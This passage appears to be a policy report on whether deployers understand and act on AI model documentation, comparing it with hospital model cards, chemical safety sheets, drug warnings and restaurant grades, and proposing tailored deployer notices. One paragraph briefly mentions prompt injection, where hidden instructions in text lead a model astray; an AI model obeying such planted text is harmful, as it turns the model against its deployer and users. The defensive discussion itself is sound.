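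The bigger problem with counting downloads is that a good warning might reduce them. If the biotechnology firm's security officer rejected an open-weight model after reading that it would readily help with dangerous laboratory work, the better decision would show up as one fewer download. If the software company downloaded a model and then cut its agent off from the open internet because of the model card, the count would be the same as if nobody had read the card. Deployers who use a model through a developer's API don't download it, so these studies miss most of the businesses that use GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

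Interviews are more direct but less precise evidence of how people read documentation. Winecoff and Bogen found that many AI practitioners look at documentation only briefly before asking questions in a meeting, and that designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists. A bank that deploys an OpenAI model has no colleague who knows the system in this way, and its closest equivalent is a written question under the EU's Code of Practice.

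### What non-experts understood

Most people who choose models for a business have no training in building them. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied readers without this training, before chatbots were common at work. They first showed sample model cards to ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. All ten doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand a standard card or know how to act on it.

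The researchers then interviewed 20 analysts from industries such as finance, education and retail for an hour each. They excluded people with university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst explored a standard card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative, thinking aloud as they did so. The analysts then tried an interactive card with plainer language, definitions, warnings and a box in which to test their own sentences.

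Almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did from the standard card alone. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three others gave the right answer but weren't confident in it. The analysts struggled partly because they had to combine information from two cards, one for the original model and one for the modified version. A deployer has a similar task with Astra's cybersecurity rating, since the test results and the definition of "Critical" are in separate documents.

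Eighteen analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand. Some of the helpful features, such as definitions and visual cues, would work just as well in an ordinary document. The comparison somewhat favours the interactive card, because every analyst had already used the standard card and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one. The errors on the standard card are therefore stronger evidence than the praise for the interactive card.

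Neither card helped much with safety. The interactive card included examples meant to prompt thought about ethical problems, but only four analysts said they could stimulate discussion. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another pointed out that a reader might take "bias" to mean a statistical fault rather than discrimination. A software engineer could similarly misread "Critical". Two analysts worried that too much guidance would give people a false sense of security. Crisan and colleagues conclude that the material on unintended uses, ethics and safety was too ambiguous to act on.

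Simplifying a document can remove explanation that some readers need. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a user study of cards that summarise the risks and benefits of particular AI uses, such as licence plate detectors. Some participants found the cards too simple. One compliance expert wanted a fuller explanation of the material, and another wanted more guidance on complex parts of the system. A bank's risk manager would probably have the same complaint about a one-page summary of a system card, because someone who has to justify a decision needs to know the reasons for the summary's conclusions.

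### Redesigned risk reports and the choice of a model

Rao and colleagues studied people who had to argue for or choose a model. They built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts a risk report for a model from the cards of similar models and records of real incidents. A language model adapts this material to the new model. The report links each risk to particular uses and suggests ways to reduce it. For example, it might link unfair results to a recruitment tool, so a reader who only wanted to filter harmful comments could skip that risk.

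The drafts need checking. In a test on well-documented models, the version the researchers chose found about 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only about 20% of the risks it produced matched a listed one. Rao and colleagues examined ten models by hand and judged that most of the extra risks were relevant and missing from the original cards.

In the first user study, 50 AI developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for use in hiring. Each did this once with the risk sections of an ordinary model card and once with a RiskRAG report on a different model. They then rated the documents from 1 to 5. RiskRAG scored 4.08 for clear ways to reduce risks, against 3.08 for the ordinary cards, and 4.46 against 3.40 for covering a wide range of risks. Its advantages in ease of understanding and relevance to the task were smaller and not statistically significant. Overall,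 74% of the developers preferred it. The developers weren't free to reject the model, so the study couldn't show whether either document would have changed a decision.

In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to subtitle speech. They first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about a real failure of a similar system, looked at risk documents for both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did one task with ordinary model cards and one with RiskRAG reports.

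Among developers, 82% switched models with RiskRAG and 76% with ordinary cards. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%. The documents were not the only possible cause, because participants had also just read about a disturbing failure, such as a speech system that invented violent language. The researchers deliberately picked models with comparable strengths and risks, so that neither was the right choice. Switching therefore doesn't show that a participant made a better decision.

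The evidence that the reports changed how people reasoned is stronger. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written explanations. With RiskRAG, developers identified more risks, proposed more remedies and argued more clearly. Designers also identified more risks and argued better, but the improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. Part of the gain may come from copying, because the RiskRAG reports supplied risks and remedies in a convenient form and the scoring rewarded people for including them.

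Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the documents. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of more careful thought, and some participants' comments support this interpretation. Others struggled at first with the RiskRAG report's chart of risks, so confusion could explain part of the drop. The type of document had no significant effect on how long people took to decide.

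These experiments are still more informative than most of what came before. In 2024 Winecoff and Bogen found limited evidence that documentation helps organisations control AI risks better. Of the 37 frameworks they reviewed, only eight came with empirical evidence about their use. They describe plausible ways documentation could help, such as informing users or prompting discussion between teams, but also found that a lack of time, incentives and authority often hindered this.

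In one study in their review, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those who had none often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups then struggled to produce a concrete plan. Similarly, an engineer at the software company might notice that a model is good at hacking but not know which of the agent's permissions to remove.

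### How businesses choose models

Limited evidence from businesses suggests that many choose models without relying on documentation. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), an account of an industry meeting on software security, reports that companies found it hard to choose outside models they could trust. Their teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), which covers an earlier meeting, participants described paying for popular models and leaving the companies that maintained them to handle software vulnerabilities and licences. These two meetings show that some businesses work this way, but not how common it is.

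Relying on a supplier is sensible for some risks. The bank can't repair a flaw in a model it doesn't control, and a contract can settle who handles customer data or pays for a failure. But a contract with the developer doesn't limit what the software company's agent can access. One participant at the March meeting said that a person needs a badge to get into the building, while the language model "gets access to everything". The participant also warned companies that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read, was their own problem.

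In the sample that Chae and colleagues studied, the amount of governance information depended on a model's developer rather than on its number of downloads. A business that picks the most-downloaded open-weight model therefore has no reason to expect better safety documentation.

People with the skills to test models tend to trust their own experience. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes interviews with eight computer science researchers, seven of whom relied heavily on trying models out. They trusted their peers most and discounted what companies claimed about their own products. Some stopped looking once they had a model that was good enough. The researchers weren't choosing models for a business, but a company with its own engineers might well do the same.

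Such tests are a good way to find out whether the bank's assistant quotes the right overdraft fee, but they are much less useful for dangerous capabilities. The bank has neither a reason nor the expertise to test whether a model can help someone grow a virus, and a recommendation from another bank would be based on the same ordinary uses. For this kind of risk, the deployer has to depend on the developer or an outside tester, even though these may be the sources it is least inclined to read or believe.

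Staff may also check a model's answers one at a time. The professionals in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025) treated everything a language model produced as an unverified draft. One company lawyer had to work in a "gray area" because their employer had no formal policy on AI. Checking drafts can catch an invented legal citation, but it wouldn't help the software company notice a customer using its agent to attack someone else.

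Documentation can still matter to people who wouldn't use it to choose a model themselves. In interviews by Crisan and colleagues, 18 of the 20 analysts said the interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. One said it would make approval for a new tool easier to get, and another imagined using six or seven cards to rule out unsuitable models. At a bank, the most important reader of a system card may therefore be an approval committee member who sees only an extract that someone else selected.

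Deployers' interest in documentation can also affect what developers write. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. If the bank never asks which tests apply to its version of a model, the developer has one less reason to answer that question in the next system card.

### Applying these findings to dangerous capability results

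None of these studies asked participants to interpret a dangerous capability result. The participants dealt with models for classifying text, screening job applicants, describing photographs and subtitling speech. Some of the findings apply to system cards better than others do.

The counts of missing sections apply directly to a deployer who picks an open-weight model from Hugging Face, but they are a poor guide to the documents for Astra, which specialist teams wrote for a company with legal duties to publish. Frontier developers are more likely to overwhelm a reader with detail than to leave sections out. Winecoff and Bogen note that even the 2023 technical reports for GPT-4 and Llama 2 could exceed 50 pages of dense technical language.

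The comprehension problems probably do apply, and may be worse. If almost half of a group of working analysts couldn't tell that a model sorted text into positive and negative, a bank's risk manager is unlikely to work out unaided what a score of 56% on a virology test means. The analysts were also paid to look at the card, so the study didn't test whether they would have opened it otherwise. A risk manager could now ask a language model to summarise a system card, much as some participants at the March 2025 meeting used such models to go through supplier contracts. This would save time, but the summary couldn't supply facts the developer had left out, and a reader without the expertise to understand the original would struggle to spot mistakes in the summary.

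RiskRAG would need changes before it could handle dangerous capabilities. It ranks risks higher if they affect many uses or have already caused harm, so a catastrophe that has never happened could rank near the bottom. It also draws on the cards of similar models, which is little help when a model is the first to acquire an ability. But it links each risk to a use and a remedy, which suits deployers well. A report on Astra in this form could link the model's hacking skill to coding agents and recommend limits on network access. It could also show the bank that the same skill matters little for a chat window that answers questions about card fees.

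How much a disclosure can achieve depends partly on who the deployer is. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform the public, but argue that model documentation is less likely to fail in this way because its intended readers are more sophisticated and technically capable. That describes the software company's engineers well, but the bank's risk manager much less well. Even people who use data and models in their work can misunderstand documentation, as the analysts did with a standard model card.

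## Hazard information for professional users in medicine and other industries

Other industries have given workers technical warnings for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The closest case to AI documentation comes from American hospitals. Since January 2025, companies that sell health record software have had to show users a standard set of facts about its predictive tools. The US government has decided to end this requirement, partly because it thinks clinicians rarely look at this information.

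### Model cards in hospital software

The requirement is part of a federal certification programme for health record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

The HTI-1 rule requires certified products to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as one that warns of sepsis or estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, says these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Users must be able to read the attributes in plain language,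 on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC calls this information a "model card".

ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the duty applies even when another company made the tool. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert through its health records company therefore gets the facts about the alert from that company. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through a cloud platform has no equivalent right under California's SB 53, which only requires the developer to publish.

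In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and dropping the model cards. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026 and removed only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still dropped the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that record companies will no longer have to build the displays, keep the information current or undergo certification audits of how they monitor the tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

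### The government's reasons and the objections

ONC's proposal gave four reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) quotes and disputes in a letter from the state's attorney general. First, most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. Second, it had found no published research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. Third, companies outside the programme could sell similar tools without the same oversight. Fourth, a lighter burden would encourage innovation.

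ONC kept much of this reasoning in the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, it concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also assigned the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the investor newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, Gayed (2026) adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost.

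A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some argued that ONC was looking at the wrong readers, because the people using the cards were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams rather than clinicians treating patients. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health information, agreed, writing that health systems request and review model cards when they consider adopting a tool and use what they learn to guide staff. It added that its physician members might not always open a card but would be more likely to distrust a tool that didn't offer one.

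AMIA also called the repeal premature. Health record companies had until the end of 2024 to comply, so ONC proposed the repeal after less than a year of experience. By then the companies had paid to build the displays, and the remaining cost was mostly maintenance.

California's attorney general based his objections partly on an inquiry into hospitals that began in 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on a seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the tools worked, and sellers often treated important information as proprietary. He argued that ONC should improve the cards if some clinicians struggled with them.

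He also pointed out that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. Model cards contain that information. After the repeal, hospitals will still have this duty but will have to get the information some other way. The FDA may not fill the gap, because many decision tools in record software fall outside its review of medical devices, and AMIA reports that recent FDA guidance narrowed the agency's oversight further.

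### Whether anyone used the cards

The quotation from ONC's proposal describes a lack of public evidence, which isn't evidence that nobody read the cards. AMIA asked ONC what literature review or other method it had used to look for evidence. Companies that make health record software could probably have supplied some, since their software can log which screens people open.

The critics mostly presented evidence of what people wanted. California's letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful. But people often don't read information they call useful. California's hospital inquiry began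 more than two years before the cards became mandatory, so it is good evidence that hospitals lacked information but can't show that the cards supplied it.

*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a governance guide for academic medical centres, comes closer to showing that hospitals use this information. It makes the source attributes a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It also reports that the rule led several major centres to adopt model cards for tools they had built themselves, though it doesn't give the exact number.

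The cards could be useful even if clinicians never opened them. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert at night can do little with a description of the tool's training data, because the hospital chose the tool months earlier. But if one committee rejected a bad tool after reading its card, that single reading could benefit thousands of patients. Page views wouldn't measure this benefit, just as download counts don't measure good decisions about AI models.

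But ONC's doubts are reasonable. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (ONC, 2024) had urged clinicians to tell their employers "show me the source attributes!", so it was fair for ONC to check whether clinicians were interested. ONC's statement about missing evidence also mentioned administrators. The most persuasive reply would have been an example of a hospital that rejected or restricted a tool because of its card, but California's letter doesn't include one.

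The evidence supports sending the cards to different readers more than it supports abolishing them. Gayed describes the display for clinicians as a screen that the health record company had to build for every tool and keep up to date. ONC could have stopped requiring that screen and still required the company to send the facts to the hospital's purchasing team. AMIA suggested that a central public collection of cards would make them easier to review and compare.

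Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, but a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get them. Elsewhere in the same rule, ONC dropped its plan to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria after commenters objected. Small and rural providers were especially worried that they couldn't secure those features by contract. Negotiating for details of a tool's training data is unlikely to be any easier for them.

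A hospital can't learn from a card how a tool performs after purchase. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has been testing AI that reviews requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review. Nonalgorithmic uses this example to argue that hospitals should record how often their own staff overrule a tool.

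### Chemical safety data sheets

A safety data sheet lists a chemical's hazards, the protective equipment people need when handling it, and what to do after a spill or injury. The manufacturer or importer supplies the sheet, and US employers must keep it where workers can consult it.

In *Comprehensibility of Material Safety Data Sheets* (1993), Kolp, Sattler and colleagues tested how well unionised manufacturing workers understood these sheets. The workers could read but understood only about 60% of the health and safety information. The researchers had asked them to read the sheets, so a worker in the middle of a shift would probably take in less.

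The sheets were also often wrong. Kolp, Williams and Burtan checked 150 of them for *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets* (1995). Only 37% described the health effects accurately, and only 11% were accurate on all of health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits, so a worker who fully understood a sheet could still have chosen the wrong gloves. Both studies are more than 30 years old. In 2012 the US adopted a fixed order of 16 sections for the sheets and standard symbols for labels, so today's sheets may be easier to understand.

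Employers made more practical use of the sheets. In a survey that Congress's audit office published in the early 1990s, about 30% of employers said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of information in a sheet. The employers were describing their own conduct and may have exaggerated, but the result supports the hospital commenters' argument, because a worker who couldn't follow a sheet may still have been safer after a purchasing manager read it.

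### Drug safety warnings

The FDA warns physicians about newly discovered drug risks through letters, public advisories and changes to drug labels. Physicians are trained to understand these warnings and they decide which drugs to prescribe, so one would expect warnings to work at least as well for them as for any other readers.

Unsafe prescribing of the heartburn drug cisapride fell only slightly after doctors received a stronger warning. The drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially in patients with certain conditions or taking certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the warning on its label, and the manufacturer wrote to physicians. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. Before the warning, 26%, 30% and 60% of patients on the drug had a condition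 or took another medicine that made it unsafe for them. Afterwards the figures were 24%, 28% and 58%. In 2000 the manufacturer took cisapride off general sale in the US and supplied it only through a restricted programme.

Physicians reacted much more strongly to warnings about antidepressants. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and advised close monitoring. In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 health plans to compare antidepressant use with earlier trends. In the second year after the warnings, use was below the expected level by 31% among adolescents, 24% among people aged 18 to 29, and 14.5% among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings didn't cover.

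Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which Lu and colleagues used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change. Critics questioned whether poisonings were a good proxy, and news coverage may have influenced patients and physicians as much as the FDA's wording did. The evidence that antidepressant use fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that the warnings caused harm.

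Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug classes in *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* and found a similar pattern. When the FDA recommended closer monitoring, physicians tended to prescribe the drug less, while monitoring rose only modestly or briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected prescribing to other groups.

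Deployers could react to a capability warning in either of these ways. A software company that is told its coding agent needs closer supervision might carry on as before, as most physicians who prescribed cisapride did. The bank might needlessly remove a model from its chat window.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display near the entrance a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared restaurants before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue became more closely tied to their hygiene. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those elsewhere in California, and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions by about 20%.

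The grades became a standard example of successful disclosure. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later examined more years of hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They attributed the earlier finding of a health benefit largely to a salmonella outbreak in southern California, which had raised hospital admissions shortly before grading began. Higher inspection scores don't necessarily show that restaurants became cleaner either, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a B could drive customers away.

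Diners almost certainly noticed and understood the grades. The grades may even have led them to choose different restaurants without making them any healthier, so people can understand a disclosure and act on it without it achieving its purpose.

### Targeted transparency

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) offer a theory of when disclosure works. They use the term "targeted transparency" for laws that require organisations to publish specific, standardised facts to achieve a public goal, such as fewer injuries. For such a law to work, readers must take in the facts and change what they do. The organisation must then notice the change and respond, as a restaurant might by cleaning its kitchen.

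According to Fung, Graham and Weil, people are most likely to use disclosed information when it fits into a decision they already make, at the time and place they make it. A hygiene grade on a restaurant's door reaches diners as they choose where to eat. Few would bother to request an inspection report from the county.

| Disclosure | Decision the reader already makes | What readers did |
|---|---|---|
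| Hygiene grade, for a diner | Where to eat | Favoured cleaner restaurants |
| Safety data sheet, for a worker | Often none, because the employer chooses the chemical | Understood about 60% in a test |
| Safety data sheet, for an employer | Which chemical to buy | About 30% reported switching to a safer one |
| Cisapride warning, for a physician | Whether to prescribe | Barely changed |
| Antidepressant warnings, for a physician | Whether to prescribe | Prescribed less, even to patients outside the warning |
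| Model card, for a clinician | Whether to act on an alert | Rarely opened it, according to ONC |
| Model card, for a hospital committee | Whether to adopt a tool | Asked for it, according to AMIA |

The theory explains the safety data sheets and hygiene grades well, and it would predict that hospital committees use model cards more than clinicians do. It explains the cisapride case less well, since physicians were already deciding whether to prescribe the drug. The warning required them to make the effort of checking each patient against a list of conditions and other medicines. Prescribing fewer antidepressants was simpler. Readers therefore also need to be able to follow a warning easily, though the easiest response may not be the best one.

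The three deployers already make decisions that a dangerous capability result could inform. When the bank approves a new supplier, it could ask whether a result is relevant to a chat window about card fees. The software company sets its agent's permissions before each release. The biotechnology firm probably has a safety committee that reviews new laboratory work and could review an AI assistant in the same way. A system card published on a developer's website on launch day may not reach the people making these decisions when they need it.

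### Where the comparison with AI fails

Models change faster than most products that carry warnings. A solvent is the same substance it was 30 years ago, so its safety data sheet needs updating only when someone learns something new about it. A developer can replace a hosted model within months, and a bank committee that meets once a quarter could approve a model shortly before the developer retires it. Deployers would need a new warning with each version and a way to see what had changed.

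Catastrophic harm from AI is also rare, which makes it hard to learn whether a warning works. Lu and colleagues could study antidepressant warnings because millions of people took the drugs and hospitals recorded what happened to them. A hospital can count the sepsis cases a tool misses. But if no customer of the software company attempts a major cyberattack, the company can't tell whether its precautions worked or were unnecessary.

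When the harm does occur, it may fall on people who have no dealings with the deployer. Diners read hygiene grades to protect themselves, and a hospital has a direct interest in the patients its tools might harm. But the victims of an attack planned with a coding agent would probably be strangers to the software company, so the company has less reason to pay for precautions.

Fung, Graham and Weil's theory depends on readers rewarding the safer product, but market pressure may favor the riskier one. The skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help an honest programmer repair one. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's perfect hacking score, whereas no restaurant advertises a C grade. If the software company's customers choose the model that is best at finding flaws, publishing the result could make the riskier model more popular.

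A deployer may also have no safer substitute, whereas diners can choose another restaurant and many employers could buy a different solvent. If the software company rejected Astra because of its hacking skill, it would probably find much the same skill in any equally good coding model. It could use a weaker model, but its product would suffer. The bank could switch to a weaker model more easily, but it would gain little safety.

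The software company's useful choice is usually how to set up the model, so a single grade ranking models by danger would help it less than a hygiene grade helps a diner choose a restaurant. The company could limit the agent's network access once per release, whereas physicians had to recheck the cisapride warning for every patient.

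## Writing guidance that deployers can act on

A developer writing guidance for deployers would start with a decision the deployer has to make and identify the facts that bear on it, rather than starting with its tests and reporting the results, as it does in a system card.

The software company, for example, has to decide whether to let its coding agent use the open internet. That depends on whether the model could attack outside systems with the agent's tools, and whether anyone would notice if it did. The company therefore needs to know which tools the model had in the developer's hacking tests, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer's monitoring covers the interface the agent uses. It doesn't need the names of the tests or the scores of earlier models. A developer could fit these three facts and a recommended setting into a short paragraph.

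Developers sometimes treat disclosure as guidance. Google tells businesses that documents based on safety tests "also offer guidance for AI researchers, deployers, and downstream developers". In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hopes that more information will "empower developers with deeper insights". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how much this approach can leave to the reader. The report arranges its safety assessments by type of danger and then largely by stage of assessment, and its contents list runs past page 90. That suits an outside expert checking Google's reasoning, but the software company would have to work out for itself what the cybersecurity chapter means for its agent's internet access.

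### Choosing what to tell each reader

Company reporting offers one way to decide what to include in guidance. Drawing on decades of work on sustainability reports, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that an AI company should first identify its readers and the decisions they face, then report what is "material". In formal reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Investors and AI researchers need different reports, because a benchmark score that helps a researcher is unlikely to mean much to an investor.

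By this test, a hacking result is material to the software company, which might restrict its agent in response, but not to the bank, which would run its chat window about card fees the same way regardless.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) write that merely stating a risk is not effective communication, because it ignores how the audience receives the message and whether anyone will act differently. They recommend telling executives who must decide whether to release a model what actions are available, what consequences each could have, and how likely and how good or bad those consequences are. A deployer needs much the same information, although its actions are smaller, such as removing one of an agent's permissions.

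A developer with thousands of business customers can't know what each of them is deciding. It could instead write for types of use, such as a chat assistant without tools or an agent that runs code, and let each business pick the description that fits. But a business might pick the wrong one, or later change its product so that the description no longer fits.

The developer would also decide which results matter to its customers, and it has a commercial reason to leave out any that might put them off. Guidance should therefore link to the full system card rather than replace it. Regulators and researchers also need results that no single deployer would use.

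An evaluation result can matter little to a deployer but a great deal to other people its product might harm. A developer that reported only what would influence a customer's purchasing decision might leave this danger out. Guidance should cover the decisions a responsible deployer would make, even if some customers would rather avoid them.

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue from experience and don't report an experiment on readers. Much of their work concerns investors, and both have ties to Partnership on AI, the organisation whose disclosure recommendations they discuss. Their definition of materiality is still useful for deployers, but someone has to test whether guidance written this way improves decisions.

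### OpenAI's page on cybersecurity checks

OpenAI wrote its *Cybersecurity checks* page for businesses that build on its models, so it is much closer to guidance than a system card is. The first sentence gives the ratings of GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI then warns that automated checks for suspicious activity may temporarily limit access to a model. The rest of the page explains how vetted access works, how to control an agent that can take sensitive actions, which errors to expect and how to appeal.

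This order suits an engineer whose product has just stopped working. OpenAI gives the exact error code, so the engineer can write software to detect it. OpenAI also admits that it is still calibrating the checks and that they may sometimes flag legitimate security work. The advice on agents is specific enough to follow and includes what to do when no reviewer is available.

The page is much less useful to a business that wants to understand its risk. OpenAI doesn't explain why either model has its rating, what the model did in tests, or whether the rating reflects a demonstrated ability or a precaution. It also doesn't describe the residual risk, such as how often harmful requests still succeed. OpenAI already publishes such a figure for GPT-6 Astra in the system card, so repeating it on this page would give attackers no new information.

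A deployer might not realise that the page applies to its model. OpenAI says that the checks cover all API models rated High or Critical, but names only the two Cyber models. Astra is also rated Critical, but a software company that uses it would have to learn this from another document.

The bank has a different difficulty, because a business with an ordinary chat product can't tell from the page that it can stop reading. A business that loses access learns how long the loss might last only from the paragraph on appeals, where OpenAI first mentions a "7-day period".

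These gaps make sense given the page's stated purpose of explaining the safeguards and their effects on API access. Apart from the advice on agents, OpenAI mainly tells deployers how to keep their service running. It could make the page more useful by adding a few sentences at the top that list every model covered and explain what those models can do, how well the safeguards work, and which kinds of product need no changes.

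### Guidance from other suppliers

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives more of the reasons for the company's safeguards, which depend on each model's abilities. Claude Opus 5 is less capable than Claude Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so it keeps biology safeguards similar to those of an older model. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so some requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5 instead. The page also lists tasks that still work, such as interpreting lab results and scanning source code for flaws. A biotechnology firm could learn from it why its assistant had changed and which scientists might notice.

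Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells engineers what to do when a filter declines a request. The response includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work can trigger either one. The deployer can have the request retried automatically on another model, including one it has already tested in its own product. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in categories where it measures few false alarms. These include biology but not cybersecurity, so a deployer can infer that mistaken refusals are more of a problem in security work, although Anthropic doesn't publish the rates on the page.

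This guidance explains very well how to handle a refused request, but that is a narrow decision, and the guidance doesn't help a deployer decide whether to let an agent use the internet at all.

Google's advice for businesses using its Gemini models is more general. In a February 2026 version, Google recommends that businesses identify their product's risks, make adjustments, test it, and monitor how people use it. It defines safety as a model's ability to avoid harming its users, for example with toxic language or stereotypes. That definition leaves out harm to other people, such as when a coding agent helps its user attack a stranger. Google also makes businesses responsible for knowing their users and the harms their product might cause, but it doesn't mention what dangerous capability tests found.

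The bank might still find this page more useful than OpenAI's. The bank's assistant is far more likely to misstate an overdraft fee than to help with a cyberattack, and Google's advice on testing and human review covers such mistakes.

Google's cloud platform has a similar focus. *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists risks such as violent content, brand damage, inaccurate answers and leaks of sensitive data, and describes filters that customers can adjust. The platform returns a code when it rejects a prompt, but one of the codes listed in *Safety and content filters* means only that the reason is unspecified. An engineer who received that code would know much less about what to change than one who received Anthropic's "cyber" category.

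Advice about the same model can also depend on the platform. In October 2026, customers on Amazon Bedrock could join Anthropic's programme for vetted security work only if they had a special data arrangement, because Bedrock did not yet support the human review of flagged activity that the programme normally requires. The developer therefore has to say which platforms a notice covers.

Deployers of open-weight models need more detailed instructions because they have to do their own monitoring. Many of the model cards that Chae and colleagues examined offer only general disclaimers. A useful notice from an open-weight developer would name the safeguards that deployers lose when they run or retrain the model, and suggest replacements.

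### One rating and three notices

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model it was treating as High in cybersecurity and biology. The statement is accurate, but none of the three example businesses would know from it what to do.

The notices below are for an invented upgrade to a hosted model that all three businesses use. The developer treats the new version as High capability in cybersecurity and monitors requests much as OpenAI does. Each notice would begin with the same statement: "The new version may be able to give substantial help with serious cyberattacks. Our tests could not rule this out, so we have added checks."

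| | Bank's chat assistant | Software company's coding agent | Biotechnology firm's laboratory assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter here? | No, if the assistant only answers questions and looks up the customer's own account | Yes, because the agent writes and runs code | Only if the assistant can run code or control equipment |
| What the developer does | Checks requests for signs of an attack; questions about cards should rarely be affected | Checks requests and may limit access; does not set the agent's permissions | Checks requests for signs of an attack; the biology safeguards have not changed |
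| What the deployer must do | No extra action | Before upgrading, limit internet access to approved sites, require human approval for risky changes, and send a safety identifier for each user | For advice only, no extra action; otherwise, keep the assistant off the network that controls equipment |
| What remains uncertain | Whether the checks will block a customer who pastes in a scam message | How the model performs with this agent's tools, which the developer did not test | What the model can do in biology, which this rating does not cover |
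| When to look again | Before the assistant gets new tools, or when the model changes | Before each new tool or model version, and in three months | Before connecting equipment, or when the biology rating changes |

It helps to tell the bank explicitly when it needs to take no extra action. Otherwise, the risk manager couldn't tell whether the developer had considered chat assistants or forgotten them. A clear answer also saves the bank from paying a consultant to interpret a hacking test. Developers already include such statements in places. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) tells readers that they don't need the programme for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

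The bank's answer depends on the condition in the first row. If the bank later lets the assistant run code on its internal systems, the notice no longer applies, and the bank should read the one for agents. The developer should therefore put the condition next to the instruction, so that a busy reader will see it.

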